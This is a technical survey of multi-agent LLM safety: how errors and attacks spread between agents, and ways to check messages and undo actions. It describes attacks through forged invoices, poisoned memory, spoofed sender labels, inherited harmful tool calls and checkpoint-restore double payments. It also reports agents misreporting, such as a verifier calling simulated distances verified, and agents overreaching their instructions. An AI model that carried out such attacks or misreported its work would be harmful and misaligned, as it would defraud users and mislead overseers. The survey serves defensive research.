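4 × 0.4 = 1.6

new cases. One case leads to 1.6, then 2.56, then about 4.1, and the tenth round alone adds about 110. A check that stops half the messages brings the number down to 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so each round is smaller than the last and the spread dies out. The average total, including the first case, is 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5.

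Epidemiologists call this multiplier the reproduction number, and an outbreak shrinks when it is below 1. In this example, a check that stops more than 37.5% of the messages is enough to bring it below 1. An imperfect check can therefore prevent a large outbreak, although the payment agent may still be one of the five remaining cases.

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, gave a false claim to one of six copies of Grok 4.3 and varied how many neighbours that copy had. With two, four and five neighbours, the claim gained an average of 0.667, 1.333 and 1.667 new adopters, which is one third of the neighbours each time. This confirms that more neighbours mean more adopters. However, the prompts stated how reliable each source was, and the model followed those figures in all 420 decisions. The one-third rate therefore comes from the experiment's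 design and is little evidence of how readily agents believe each other in practice.

### What the simple model leaves out

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, apply epidemic theory to unsafe behaviour that passes between agents. In the simplest case, their reproduction number is also contacts times adoption:

R₀ = *d* × *q*

Here *q* is the chance that a recipient adopts the behaviour, and *d* is the number of handoffs an affected agent makes before it recovers or someone isolates it. So isolating agents twice as fast reduces the spread as much as stopping half their messages.

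Recovery has to be fairly quick to help. *AgentWorm* (2026) projects the spread of an attack when each agent has five contacts and 40% of attempts succeed, which gives a reproduction number of 2.0. If operators clean only 5% of affected agents in each round, the projection levels off with about 95% of agents affected, because cleaned agents can be affected again.

Wu and colleagues list several things that shift the threshold. A real system has a limited number of agents, so an error has only so many agents it can reach. Agents contact the same partners repeatedly. Different models adopt errors at different rates, so a single rate has to be replaced by a table of rates for each pair of models. Rules that block certain actions also interrupt the chain.

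An agent can become more likely to adopt a harmful output after repeated contact with affected agents. If a single message persuades it 40% of the time and each attempt is independent, one message from each of two affected agents will persuade it 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the time.

Shared causes are a more serious problem for the calculation above. A check that stops half the messages might have an even chance of stopping each one, or it might catch half of the errors every time they appear and never catch the rest. In the second case, an error that the check misses still spreads at 1.6, regardless of the average.

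Averages also hide large differences between agents. In simulations for *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), 43% of the agents infected early never infected another, while the top 20% caused 62% of the infections.

Wu and colleagues tested whether information could pass between supposedly separate test environments and whether an agent would act on unsafe work it received. They did not test a complete chain or observe an outbreak. Their theory explains how rare individual failures could become a collective one, but not how often this happens.

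### Five checks on a payment request

Checks on a message range from a few lines of ordinary code to another model call. In rough order of cost, the company could apply these to the office agent's request:

| Check | Question about the payment request | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Message format | Does it name a supplier, an amount and a valid account number? | Any valid account number |
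| Sender's authority | May this agent request this payment, for this person? | A wrong number from an authorised sender |
| Origin of each claim | Where did the account number come from? | An error in a trusted source |
| The outside world | Does the number match the supplier register? | An error in the register |
| Review by a separate model | Does the request fit the invoice and the bookkeeper's instructions? | Errors that the reviewer shares |

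A format check catches surprisingly crude errors by agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes agents passing placeholders such as `YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY` to tools, which then reported success.

### Authority does not come with the message

Checking a message's authority requires first knowing who sent it. An attacker can make a compromised agent label its output as coming from a "Security Auditor", and *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* warns that some interfaces will then display that output with a trust badge. The harness should therefore attach the sender's identity cryptographically, where the model can't change it.

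A genuine sender may still pass on a bad request. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on multi-agent security, describes attacks in which outside content passes through several honest agents to one that can run code or send email. Each handoff looks valid to the next agent, but the original purpose and limits get lost.

Wu and colleagues measured how strongly inherited work influences an agent. In 20 scenarios, they gave an agent a predecessor's history that ended in a harmful tool call waiting to run, with the message "Continue". They compared this with an ordinary task and with a direct request for the same harmful action:

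| Model | Harm on ordinary tasks | Harm after a direct request | Harm after inherited work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

A model that usually refuses a harmful request may therefore carry it out when the request looks like work in progress. The numbers are rough, since each scenario ran once per condition and a model modified to refuse less wrote the histories. Runs with shorter excerpts of the histories suggest that complete tool calls are one reason for the effect. With GLM-5.3-Flash, all six harmful outcomes occurred among the 22 runs whose excerpt ended in a complete tool call, and none among the other 38. It may be safer for agents to hand over facts and requests instead of ready-made tool calls.

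Wu and colleagues conclude that history is not authorisation, so the system should check authority again whenever one agent takes over work from another.

### Tracing and testing each claim

Labels can travel with messages between agents as they do with tool results, but one label for a whole message doesn't show which statement in it is wrong. Xie and colleagues built a layer that checks claims one at a time:

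1. It intercepts a message and splits it into separate claims.
2. It compares each claim with a graph of confirmed claims, which also records where they came from.
3. It releases claims that the graph supports. If a claim contradicts the graph, it returns the message to the sender with the conflicting evidence and asks for a rewrite. A limit on retries prevents an endless loop.
4. It handles uncertain claims according to a policy. The cheapest policy forwards them with a warning. A balanced one verifies only those from influential agents, such as coordinators, and the strict one verifies them all with outside evidence and a language model.

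The layer kept the planted error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs. A supplier's new account number would be hard for it to check, because the graph has nothing to compare the number with. Under the policy that uses the fewest resources, the number goes through with a warning that the payment agent may ignore. Claim-by-claim checks can also miss a message that misleads only as a whole. Yang and colleagues cite a study in which individually truthful reports led a group of agents to a false conclusion.

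Checking an agent's belief against the outside world avoids some of these problems. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that needed to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for Alex to reply. Looking up the actual recipient would have exposed the mistake. For a payment, the equivalent check is the lookup in the supplier register.

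### Finding the agents an error has reached

Once an error has spread, blocking its first source is not enough. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attacking agents, which an outsider controls, from infected agents, which began with a correct answer but were persuaded to abandon it. When the test system dealt only with the attackers, the infected agents kept passing on the false information. After three rounds, the attack success rate was 11% higher for poisoned memories and 30% higher for tool attacks than when the system dealt with both groups.

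INFA-Guard repeats these steps after each round of conversation:

1. It converts the agents' messages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and records how each agent's messages have changed.
2. A neural network uses these numbers, and the pattern of who talks to whom, to estimate how likely each agent is to be attacking or infected.
3. INFA-Guard corrects implausible results. An infected agent must have caught the error from a neighbour, so if all its neighbours look healthy, either the agent is healthy too or one of the neighbours is not.
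4. It replaces each suspected attacker with a copy of a healthy agent.
5. A language model removes harmful content from the infected agents' replies. These agents stay in the group and can recover as they read correct messages.

The table gives the share of agents with wrong or malicious outputs after three rounds:

| Attack | GPT-4o-mini, no defence | GPT-4o-mini, INFA-Guard | Qwen3-235B, no defence | Qwen3-235B, INFA-Guard |
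|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading prompts, common-sense questions | 59.3% | 23.3% | 79.3% | 13.4% |
| Misleading prompts, exam questions | 41.0% | 15.0% | 58.3% | 20.0% |
| Misleading prompts, maths problems | 18.0% | 6.7% | 11.0% | 3.3% |
| Tool attacks | 67.5% | 2.1% | 14.3% | 3.7% |
| Poisoned memory | 38.3% | 6.1% | 44.0% | 8.7% |

INFA-Guard reduced the average rate from 43% to 10%, compared with 16% for G-Safeguard, an earlier defence that looks only for attackers. INFA-Guard was best or tied for best in nine of the ten comparisons, the exception being tool attacks on Qwen3-235B, where the AgentSafe defence reached 0.3%. Without retraining, INFA-Guard also reduced the rate from 17.3% to 9.2% in a group of 50 agents. It used 7.2% more input tokens and 9.3% more output tokens.

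These are good results for groups of agents that answer the same question, but the method fits the invoice example less well. The detector needs labelled examples of attacks, and it has to observe at least one round of conversation. By then, the payment agent may have sent the money, so the company would have to hold the transfer until the check is done. Replacement is also a problem, because INFA-Guard copies the healthy agent's role, memory and tools. If it replaced the office agent with a copy of the payment agent, the company would lose its mail handling and have two agents that can make transfers.

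### Evidence that nobody used

Many errors leave signs that another agent could have noticed. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems, mostly on research questions and programming tasks. In 68 of them (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88% of those 68, no agent acted on it. Usually the evidence was in an agent's input and the agent never mentioned it. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

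Other agents were little help as checkers. Something flagged a problem in 29 runs, but an agent other than the one at fault or its coordinator did so in only three. There was some response in 34 runs, usually a retry or a new plan. Four responses removed part of the faulty state, and none removed all of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but was still based on the same false belief, so the problem returned in another form.

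Wang and colleagues also recorded which controls could have addressed each error. An independent judge that read the unused evidence could have done so in 74% of runs, holding the task and its limits fixed from the start in 67%, checking beliefs against the environment in 43%, and recording the source of stored facts in 38%. But recording sources was most often the most direct remedy, mainly because it would have rejected facts that agents had made up.

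Claude, a language model, did all the annotation, and Wang and colleagues have no figures on how far human annotators would agree with it. For 88 of the runs, they could compare the step where Claude placed the start of the error with the step a human had labelled as the decisive mistake. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of those runs. This is only a partial check, because where an error began and which mistake was decisive are slightly different questions. The percentages for the controls are judgements from reading the records, and nobody reran the agents with those controls in place.

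The sample also contains only failures. If an agent notices contrary evidence and corrects the error, the run may succeed and never enter the sample. The 88% therefore doesn't measure how often agents ignore such evidence in general. Still, many of the failures were detectable with information the system already had.

### Nine reviewers, two opinions

Adding reviewers helps most if they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on judging how two sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The effective number of independent votes among *k* judges is

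*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

where *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.18 votes. However many judges with that correlation one adds, the number never exceeds about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. If the judges had erred independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Even unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap. Many of the test sentences were chosen because people disagree about them, and the models are now old, so the exact numbers may not carry over to payment requests.

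Choosing a reviewer from another provider may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges accept wrong answers that match their own errors, especially when the answers come from models by the same provider. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. Using a different type of model may not help either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two types made errors in the same places. Looking for contradictions between answers can expose some errors, but *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that answers can share an error without contradicting each other.

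Using different evidence is a more dependable way to get an independent check. Two models that read the same forged invoice may both accept it, but a lookup in the register or a phone call to the supplier provides information that the fraudster didn't write.

### Reviewers that believe what they read

A reviewer reads text that may come from an attacker, so the attacker can try to persuade it too. Zhou and colleagues' comparison included an "inspector" agent that reviews the others' messages. On common-sense questions, it reduced the share of misled agents from 59.3% to 26.9% with GPT-4o-mini, but only from 79.3% to 76.3% with Qwen3-235B. Another defence, in which agents challenged one another's answers, raised the success rate of attacks through poisoned memory from 44.0% to 54.3% with Qwen3-235B. These results show that a reviewer's value depends heavily on the model and the attack, but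 they don't show why the reviewers failed.

Limiting what the reviewer reads should help. It needs the bookkeeper's original request, the invoice and the register entry, but not the office agent's explanation of why the payment is urgent. It needs the original request because agents can also garble the task. In 20% of the runs that Wang and colleagues examined from one system, the manager had given its team the wrong task. A reviewer that saw only the manager's version could approve a correct answer to the wrong task. The invoice can still contain hostile text, so the reviewer should be a quarantined model.

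### What checks cost the group

Checks can also stop agents from helping one another. *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, which Wu and colleagues cite, found that defences against instructions that spread between agents can impair collaboration. For example, a payment agent that rejects every message won't act on the office agent's mistakes, but it also can't pay any invoices.

Niu and colleagues work out this conflict for the number of links between agents. Suppose each agent's own answer is right 65% of the time, and agents take a majority vote with their neighbours. If errors are independent, each agent needs 16 neighbours to be right 90% of the time. But links also carry errors, and the reproduction number is at least

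*k* × *τ* × *q*

where *k* is the number of neighbours each agent needs, *τ* is how much exposure each link gives and *q* is the chance of adoption after exposure. With 16 neighbours and *τ* = 0.12, an adoption rate of one third gives 0.64, so a group can be both accurate and safe from large outbreaks. At two thirds the result is 1.28, and no arrangement of links achieves both.

Real models make some of the same errors, so extra neighbours improve accuracy less than in this calculation. The links still carry mistakes, which favours having fewer of them. A company can also limit how much each agent sends in total. Niu and colleagues show that when this total is fixed, adding recipients no longer raises the reproduction number, because each recipient gets a smaller share of the messages.

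Checks that take little time or compute can run on every message, and more demanding ones only on messages that lead to something hard to undo. The office agent's question about an invoice date doesn't need review by a second model, but its request for a transfer to a new account needs a register lookup.

Who can apply these checks depends on who controls the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), distinguishes systems run by one organisation, systems that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. Inside the company, one team can inspect every message and isolate either agent. If the supplier's agent sends the invoice, the company can't examine that agent's memory or replace it. The company can still check the invoice's format and compare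 the account number with its register, but it can prove the sender's identity only through a system that both companies accept.

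## Undoing actions that have taken effect

Suppose the bookkeeper reads the office agent's report a day after the bank accepted the transfer, and notices that the account number is wrong. The effect has committed, so the company has to recover from it. A sensible order is:

1. **Stop the agents**, so that they make no more payments to the same account.
2. **Withdraw their credentials**, in case a sub-agent or a scheduled script is still running.
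3. **Find everything derived from the wrong number**, including table rows, notes, messages and other payments.
4. **Restore local state**, such as the invoice table.
5. **Compensate for outside effects**, in this case by asking the bank to recall the transfer.
6. **Clear stored notes** that would bring the number back next month.

Tracing comes before restoring because the restored table won't show which invoices used the wrong number. The payment recall can start earlier if someone is free to phone the bank, since the recipient may move the money at any time. The agents should stay off until the last step is done.

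### Stopping the agents and tracing the damage

Pausing an agent does not remove its permissions. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, treats pausing, narrowing authority and rolling back as separate interventions. In this design, an agent that acts for others has only the permissions that everyone in the chain holds and that have not expired:

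authority = *P*₁ ∩ *P*₂ ∩ … ∩ *P*ₙ

If the bookkeeper delegates to the office agent, which delegates to the payment agent, removing the office agent's right to request payments also removes that right from the payment agent for that task. Tallam has tested the core of the policy engine but not the whole system with live agents.

Forgotten sub-agents need a different safeguard because people may not know they exist. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, describes a protocol by Deochake and colleagues in which a sub-agent's authority expires within a fixed time after its parent stops sending signals.

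Tracing depends on records the system made before anything went wrong. Ding and colleagues argue that every action should reference the stored records that justified it, so that one bad record leads to a limited list of decisions to repair. Without such references, the company can search for the wrong account number, but it will miss any decision that the fraudster's email influenced without the number being copied.

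### Five classes of reversibility

What the company can do about each item on that list depends on the kind of action. In November 2026, Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted tool calls into five classes:

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Reading the supplier register | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | Putting the exact earlier state back | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
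| R2, compensable | A known further action with a limited cost | Placing an order that the company can cancel for a fixed fee | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Changing who can log in to the accounts | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing works | Emailing the supplier register to a stranger | Never act alone |

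An action is in R1 only if the system has a full record of the earlier state, the agent or its user already has the right to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A disclosed secret is therefore in R4 even if the company deletes the message, because the recipient may have read it. A refund function does not by itself put a payment in R2, since the refund may not undo the payment's other consequences.

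A call takes the class of its most serious effect, and an unclassified tool counts as R4. An earlier scheme, *Revisable by Design* (2026), also treats an action as irreversible if offsetting it would cost too much.

Waghmare and Sufi assigned draft classes to 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. Of the 203 tools that change something, they put 115 in R4 and only 49 in R1 or R2. These labels are rough. Sufi later reviewed a sample of 148 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, and agreed with the draft on 75. The new rating was higher for 67 and lower for six, often because of different assumptions about who might have seen a change.

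A pipeline can also use the classes to decide when an agent must ask for approval before acting. Waghmare and Sufi applied such a rule to 1,209 recorded runs without attacks, and the agents would have had to ask 1,904 times. Of the 770 runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have needed no approval. A company would probably have to set R2 budgets to keep the number of requests bearable.

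Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, look for a way back before each action. Their software searches a handwritten list of undo relations for a sequence that would reverse the call. Each step gets the score

*w* × (1 − loss)

where *w* is the list author's confidence in the relation and "loss" stands for costs such as a cancellation fee. An irreversible step scores 0. The weakest step sets the score for the sequence, and POLAR refuses the call if the score is below 0.80. With full confidence and a loss of 0.3, for example, a cancellable booking would score 0.7 and POLAR would refuse it.

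POLAR improved average task scores in only eight of 18 pairings of model and task type. Four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on airline tasks, while stronger models mostly did worse. Kang and colleagues note that these scores don't measure how much harm the refusals prevented.

### Restoring files without erasing later work

Restoring a saved copy of a file to undo an agent's edit can also erase changes people made afterwards. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, a colleague edited a file after an agent did, and restoring the whole saved copy erased the colleague's work every time. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, removed only the agent's edit if the colleague had changed a different paragraph. If both had changed the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

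Databases and version histories had the same problem. Deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had added since, although the database then looked just as it had before the agent acted. In Git, which tracks versions of files, undoing "the last commit" removed a colleague's later commit and left the agent's in place. Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to expose weaknesses, so the cases don't show how often such losses happen. But they do show that a recovery test has to check both that the agent's change is gone and that everyone else's work is still there.

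Chen and colleagues compared Git with Cordon, their system that keeps an agent's changes in a shadow copy until a check has passed. They scripted five failed tasks, ran each three times without a language model, rolled back the failed step and checked whether the task could continue:

| Method | Rollback alone | Whole recovery | Files left changed (median) | Resumed tasks that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
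| Cordon | 4.17 ms | 178.95 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 10.99 ms | 100.12 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 12.27 ms | 100.38 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 21.74 ms | 111.47 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

The first two Git methods failed because they ignore new, untracked files. Adding the clean command removed those files, but Git still failed on the task where the agent had changed file permissions. Cordon's rollback is fastest because it does most of the work in advance, which also makes its whole recovery take longer. The difference is less than a tenth of a second, so completeness is the better reason to choose Cordon.

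Cordon's result covers changes still in the shadow copy. Once Cordon has released an email or a payment, it can only record what happened and help with compensation.

### Sagas and compensation

Databases faced this problem long before agents did, because keeping a transaction open for hours holds up everyone else. In *Sagas* (1987), Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed splitting a long transaction into short ones, each paired with a compensating action that offsets it. If *T*₁ books a flight, *T*₂ books a hotel and *T*₃ fails to book a car, the system runs

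*T*₁, *T*₂, *C*₂, *C*₁

where *C*₂ cancels the hotel and *C*₁ cancels the flight. The order is reversed because later steps may depend on earlier ones. Unlike a cancelled database transaction, a saga is visible while it runs, so the hotel sees both the booking and the cancellation.

A programmer who writes a saga knows the steps in advance, but an agent chooses them as it goes. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, therefore build the saga from a log of what the agent actually did:

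1. RAC records every tool call, with its inputs and result.
2. If a call fails, RAC tries it again when the fault looks temporary, then looks for another tool that could do the job.
3. If that fails too, RAC reads the log backwards and finds the paired undo action for each completed call. The developer or the tool's description can supply the pairs. Otherwise, a language model guesses them.
4. RAC fills in the undo action's inputs from the log, such as the booking reference for a cancellation, and runs it.
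5. It gives the agent a summary of what it has undone. If an undo action fails, it reports an error to the user.

Perera and colleagues compared RAC with an ordinary agent and with SagaLLM, which has a language model plan the task and its undo actions in advance. All three used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model that is now old. On the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, a run could also succeed by declining the task without leaving side effects:

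| | Ordinary agent | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline tasks, success | 82% | 97% | 97% |
| Airline tasks, time | 52 s | 76 s | 50 s |
| Retail tasks, success | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Retail tasks, time | 28 s | 65 s | 22 s |
| Telecom tasks, success | 45% | 100% | 99% |
| Telecom tasks, fully completed | 1% | 2% | 99% |
| Telecom tasks, time | 16 s | 32 s | 58 s |

RAC was slower on the telecom tasks and used 76% more tokens than SagaLLM, but it was the only system that did the work instead of declining it. The comparison with SagaLLM is uncertain because Perera and colleagues had to modify its published code to get it to run.

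These scores mostly reflect how well the systems handle failures, including by retrying. The most direct test of undoing was the "Grand Rollback" task, in which the agent books flights for three people, the third booking always fails, and the agent has to cancel the other two. RAC succeeded in two of three runs, SagaLLM in one and the ordinary agent in none. With GPT-5.4, a stronger model, all three failed every run. So there is little evidence yet that RAC can reliably undo several steps in a row.

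RAC also has three limitations that affect the supplier payment. It normally starts when a tool reports an error, but a transfer to the wrong account reports success. A developer can add a check for such mistakes, but the check has to detect that the account number is wrong. RAC also undoes the whole task, so it would try to reverse nine correct payments along with the wrong one. The third limitation is that if RAC finds no undo action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this rule so that harmless actions like printing a message don't cause errors, but it means RAC could fail to attempt a recall of a bank transfer. Treating unknown tools as irreversible, as Waghmare and Sufi do, is safer.

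Wang and colleagues note that compensation can also fail. They describe Planarian, which restores local files from a snapshot and replays recorded undo actions for remote changes. It works only if those undo actions exist and succeed.

### Paying twice after a restore

Many agent frameworks can save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the agent's state, and return to it after a crash. This creates a fault peculiar to agents, in which the agent repeats an action it has already taken. Suppose the office agent has paid an invoice when another tool crashes, and the framework restores a checkpoint from just before the payment. The bank still has the transfer, but the agent's record of paying is gone, so the agent pays again.

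Banks and other services normally catch such repeats with a request ID. If a program sends the same ID twice, the service ignores the second request. But *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this relies on the restored program sending an identical request. A language model writes the request again from scratch, often with a new ID, so the bank treats it as a new payment. Even with the model's randomness set to zero, rounding differences in the hardware can change its output.

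Zheng and colleagues tested this with Claude Code, the Qwen3-32B model and a simulated bank. The agent paid twice in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. A dishonest payee who controls one of the agent's tools could cause the crash on purpose and collect another payment each time.

Rewinding an agent can also restore a permission it has already used. In another example, a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data with a single-use token. After the deletion, an employee rewinds the agent to the moment when it still held the token and tells it to delete a different customer's data. The second deletion succeeded in both attempts when the server checked only the token's signature, but never when the server kept its own list of used tokens.

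ACRFence would sit between the agent and its tools and keep a log of irreversible calls that survives a restore. Afterwards, a small language model compares each new call with the log. It ignores details that normally vary, such as request IDs and times, and looks at those that show the intention, such as the amount and the recipient:

- **If the call means the same as a logged one**, ACRFence returns the old result without running the tool again.
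- **If it differs**, for example in the recipient, ACRFence blocks it, shows the agent the earlier call, and requires an explicit decision to start a new branch.
- **If it reuses a spent credential**, ACRFence warns the agent before the call goes out.

Zheng and colleagues have demonstrated the attacks but not yet built or tested the defence. The comparing model could make mistakes, such as treating two real invoices for the same amount as one. A simpler measure for payments is to have ordinary software generate the request ID from the invoice number, so that a restored agent sends the same ID as before. Cordon also keeps the ID outside the model. After a crash, it resends a released action only with evidence that the first attempt didn't go through.

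Agent frameworks can repeat actions even when no model is involved. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested five frameworks without a language model. After a crash, LangGraph reran work it had already recorded as done, and CrewAI repeated completed actions, contrary to its documentation. Khan also had several processes resume at once from the same human approval. In 36 of 40 test conditions, every process carried out the approved action, so one approval could have led to several payments. Khan has built and tested an optional fix that lets one process continue and refuses the rest.

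Keeping the agent's whole memory through a restore would stop it from repeating some actions, but the agent may then believe that a row it added to the invoice table still exists when the restore has removed it. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes how such remembered facts become outdated, and treats what to keep as a separate decision. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and environment together, and carries over a separate memory of earlier attempts. For the invoice, that memory should include the payment, which still exists, but not the table row.

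### Clearing the notes

Deleting the office agent's note about the supplier does not remove any other stored items that came from it. Ding and colleagues list summaries, search indexes, saved prompts, shared memories and learned procedures as places where a deleted fact can survive. They cite a benchmark by Jung and colleagues, in which memory systems scored 3% and 1% on two tests of whether a change reached the entries that depended on it. Consumer products have similar gaps. In ChatGPT, for example, deleting a saved memory does not delete the chats and files that may contain the same fact.

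Zhao and colleagues, whose work the survey also covers, propose a safer order. The system first withdraws everything derived from the bad record, then restores each item only after rebuilding it from sources that are still valid and checking the result. This requires tracking what each item was derived from, and summaries often lose that information. An account number in a note without a source is especially hard to deal with, because nobody can tell whether it came from the register or the fraudster.

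### How often recovery is available

Ding and colleagues examined 435 works on persistent agents and found that 27 (6%) provide some form of rollback. The share rose from zero before 2025 to 9.5% in 2026. These figures overstate how often a system can reverse an effect on the outside world, such as a payment, because they also count restoring the agent's own stored data and undoing a partly finished task. Ding and colleagues consider reversing outside effects rarer still.

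The survey counts mostly research publications, so it doesn't show what share of agents in use can recover. Rewinding is a common feature in products such as Cursor and Claude Code, but it doesn't undo changes in outside services, as Google warns in the documentation for its agent toolkit. In their own survey of 12 major frameworks, Zheng and colleagues found none that guarantees a tool call will take effect only once.

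### Recalling the supplier payment

Unlike the local repairs, a recall depends on the banks and the recipient. Suppose the invoice was for €8,000. The recall may return all of the money, none of it, or only what is left in the recipient's account. If €3,000 comes back, the company has lost €5,000, and it still owes the real supplier €8,000.

The chances of recovering the money depend partly on how the account number went wrong. If the model took it from the wrong row of the register, the money went to another of the company's suppliers, which has a business relationship to protect and will probably return it. If a fraudster supplied the number, they have a strong incentive to empty the account quickly. Since the company can't know in advance whether it would get the money back, it should treat a transfer to a new account as at least R3 and have a person approve it before it goes out.

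The company then has to pay the real supplier with a second transfer for the same invoice. If software generates the request ID from the invoice number alone, the bank may reject this payment as a repeat, so the bookkeeper needs a way to authorise a new ID. That authorisation should name the correct account, which the bookkeeper has confirmed by calling the phone number in the register.

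## What the defences cost and cover, alone and combined

No defence in the earlier sections covers every cause of a bad output and every kind of effect, so a company has to combine several. Each one adds running time, uses more tokens, leaves some tasks unfinished, takes up people's attention or needs work to set up. In the table below, "overreach" means that a model pursues its task in a way its instructions forbid.

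Most of the figures come from tests in the earlier sections. Those for CaMeL come from several groups, including Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, and *ToolFence* (2026), a paper on a permission system for agents. Narisetty and colleagues measured Progent, and the figures for human approval come from Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*

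| Defence | Causes covered | Effects covered | Main blind spot | Running cost in tests | Set-up labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context labels | Injection, and some leaks from other causes | Calls to labelled tools | Wrong data from a trusted source | Tasks finished with nobody to ask: 35.3%, down from 94.1%. Approvals per finished task: 1.8, down from 6.7 | Labels and a policy for every tool |
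| Quarantine with labels (FIDES) | Injection, and some leaks from other causes | Calls to labelled tools | False statements in untrusted text | Banking tasks finished: 56.2%, down from 96.2%. Approvals on AgentDojo: 18.8, down from 48.2. Extra model calls | Labels, policies and answer formats |
| Plan fixed in advance (CaMeL) | Injection | Calls in the plan | Tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads | About 2.8 times the tokens and up to 13 times the time. AgentDojo tasks finished: 7 to 51 points fewer | A rebuilt agent, and policies for each set of tools |
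| Permission rules (Progent) | Injection and some overreach | Tool calls outside the task | Harm through a permitted call | About 15 times the model calls. Tasks finished under attack: 27.1%, down from 45.2% | Low, since a proxy can enforce the rules on an existing agent |
| Staging (Cordon) | All three, where a rule describes the harm | File changes, messages and payments | Effects it can't observe or delay | 22% to 23% of running time. No clear loss of tasks | Rules, and a description of each tool |
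| Sandbox | All three | Files, programs and network connections | Harm through permitted routes | From almost no delay to a virtual machine's start-up time. 84% fewer prompts in Claude Code | Minimal to high |
| Checks between agents (INFA-Guard) | Errors that spread, whatever their cause | Messages | Harm done before the first check | 7.2% more input tokens and 9.3% more output tokens | Labelled examples of attacks |
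| Undoing (RAC) | All three, once somebody notices | Actions with a known reverse | Disclosed secrets, and money nobody returns | From 6 seconds saved to 42 seconds added per task | An undo action for each tool |
| Human approval | All three | Whatever the person sees | Plausible requests, and habit | 142 seconds for 18 actions | Low |

### Why the figures don't compare

These figures can't be used to rank the defences, because they come from different tests. The context-label figures come from GPT-6.2 Sol under a worst-case attack, the FIDES figures from much older models, and the Progent figures from a small open model that finished fewer than half its tasks even without a defence. Several groups have run CaMeL on AgentDojo, and their results show how much the test matters. One of these runs is reported in *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on another permission system.

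| Model | Who ran the test | Tasks finished, no defence | Tasks finished, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | CaMeL's designers | 84% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Ma and colleagues | 77.2% | 52.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Ma and colleagues | 66.7% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3-max | *ToolFence* | 66.3% | 43.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Ma and colleagues | 89.5% | 38.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Li and colleagues | 75.7% | 60.0% |

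The last two rows use the same model and benchmark, but CaMeL lowers the model's score by 51 percentage points in one and 16 in the other. Ma and colleagues left out AgentDojo's office tasks, which may explain part of the difference. They also found that attacks on CaMeL succeeded at most 1.8% of the time with any model, while Li and colleagues report 28% to 36% for the most successful group of attacks on two of their three models. All three groups that reran CaMeL have competing defences of their own, so they had less reason to spend weeks tuning CaMeL's policies.

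In its designers' tests, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent. In a timing test on 200 AgentDojo cases, *ToolFence* reports 81.7 seconds per task with CaMeL and 6.3 seconds without it. CaMeL takes longer because it calls the model repeatedly to write and revise its program. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) tested CaMeL on 17 computer-use tasks. Input tokens rose by 64%, and output tokens rose about 35-fold, from 13,120 to 456,105. The defended agent had five attempts at each task, and the extra attempts may account for part of the increase.

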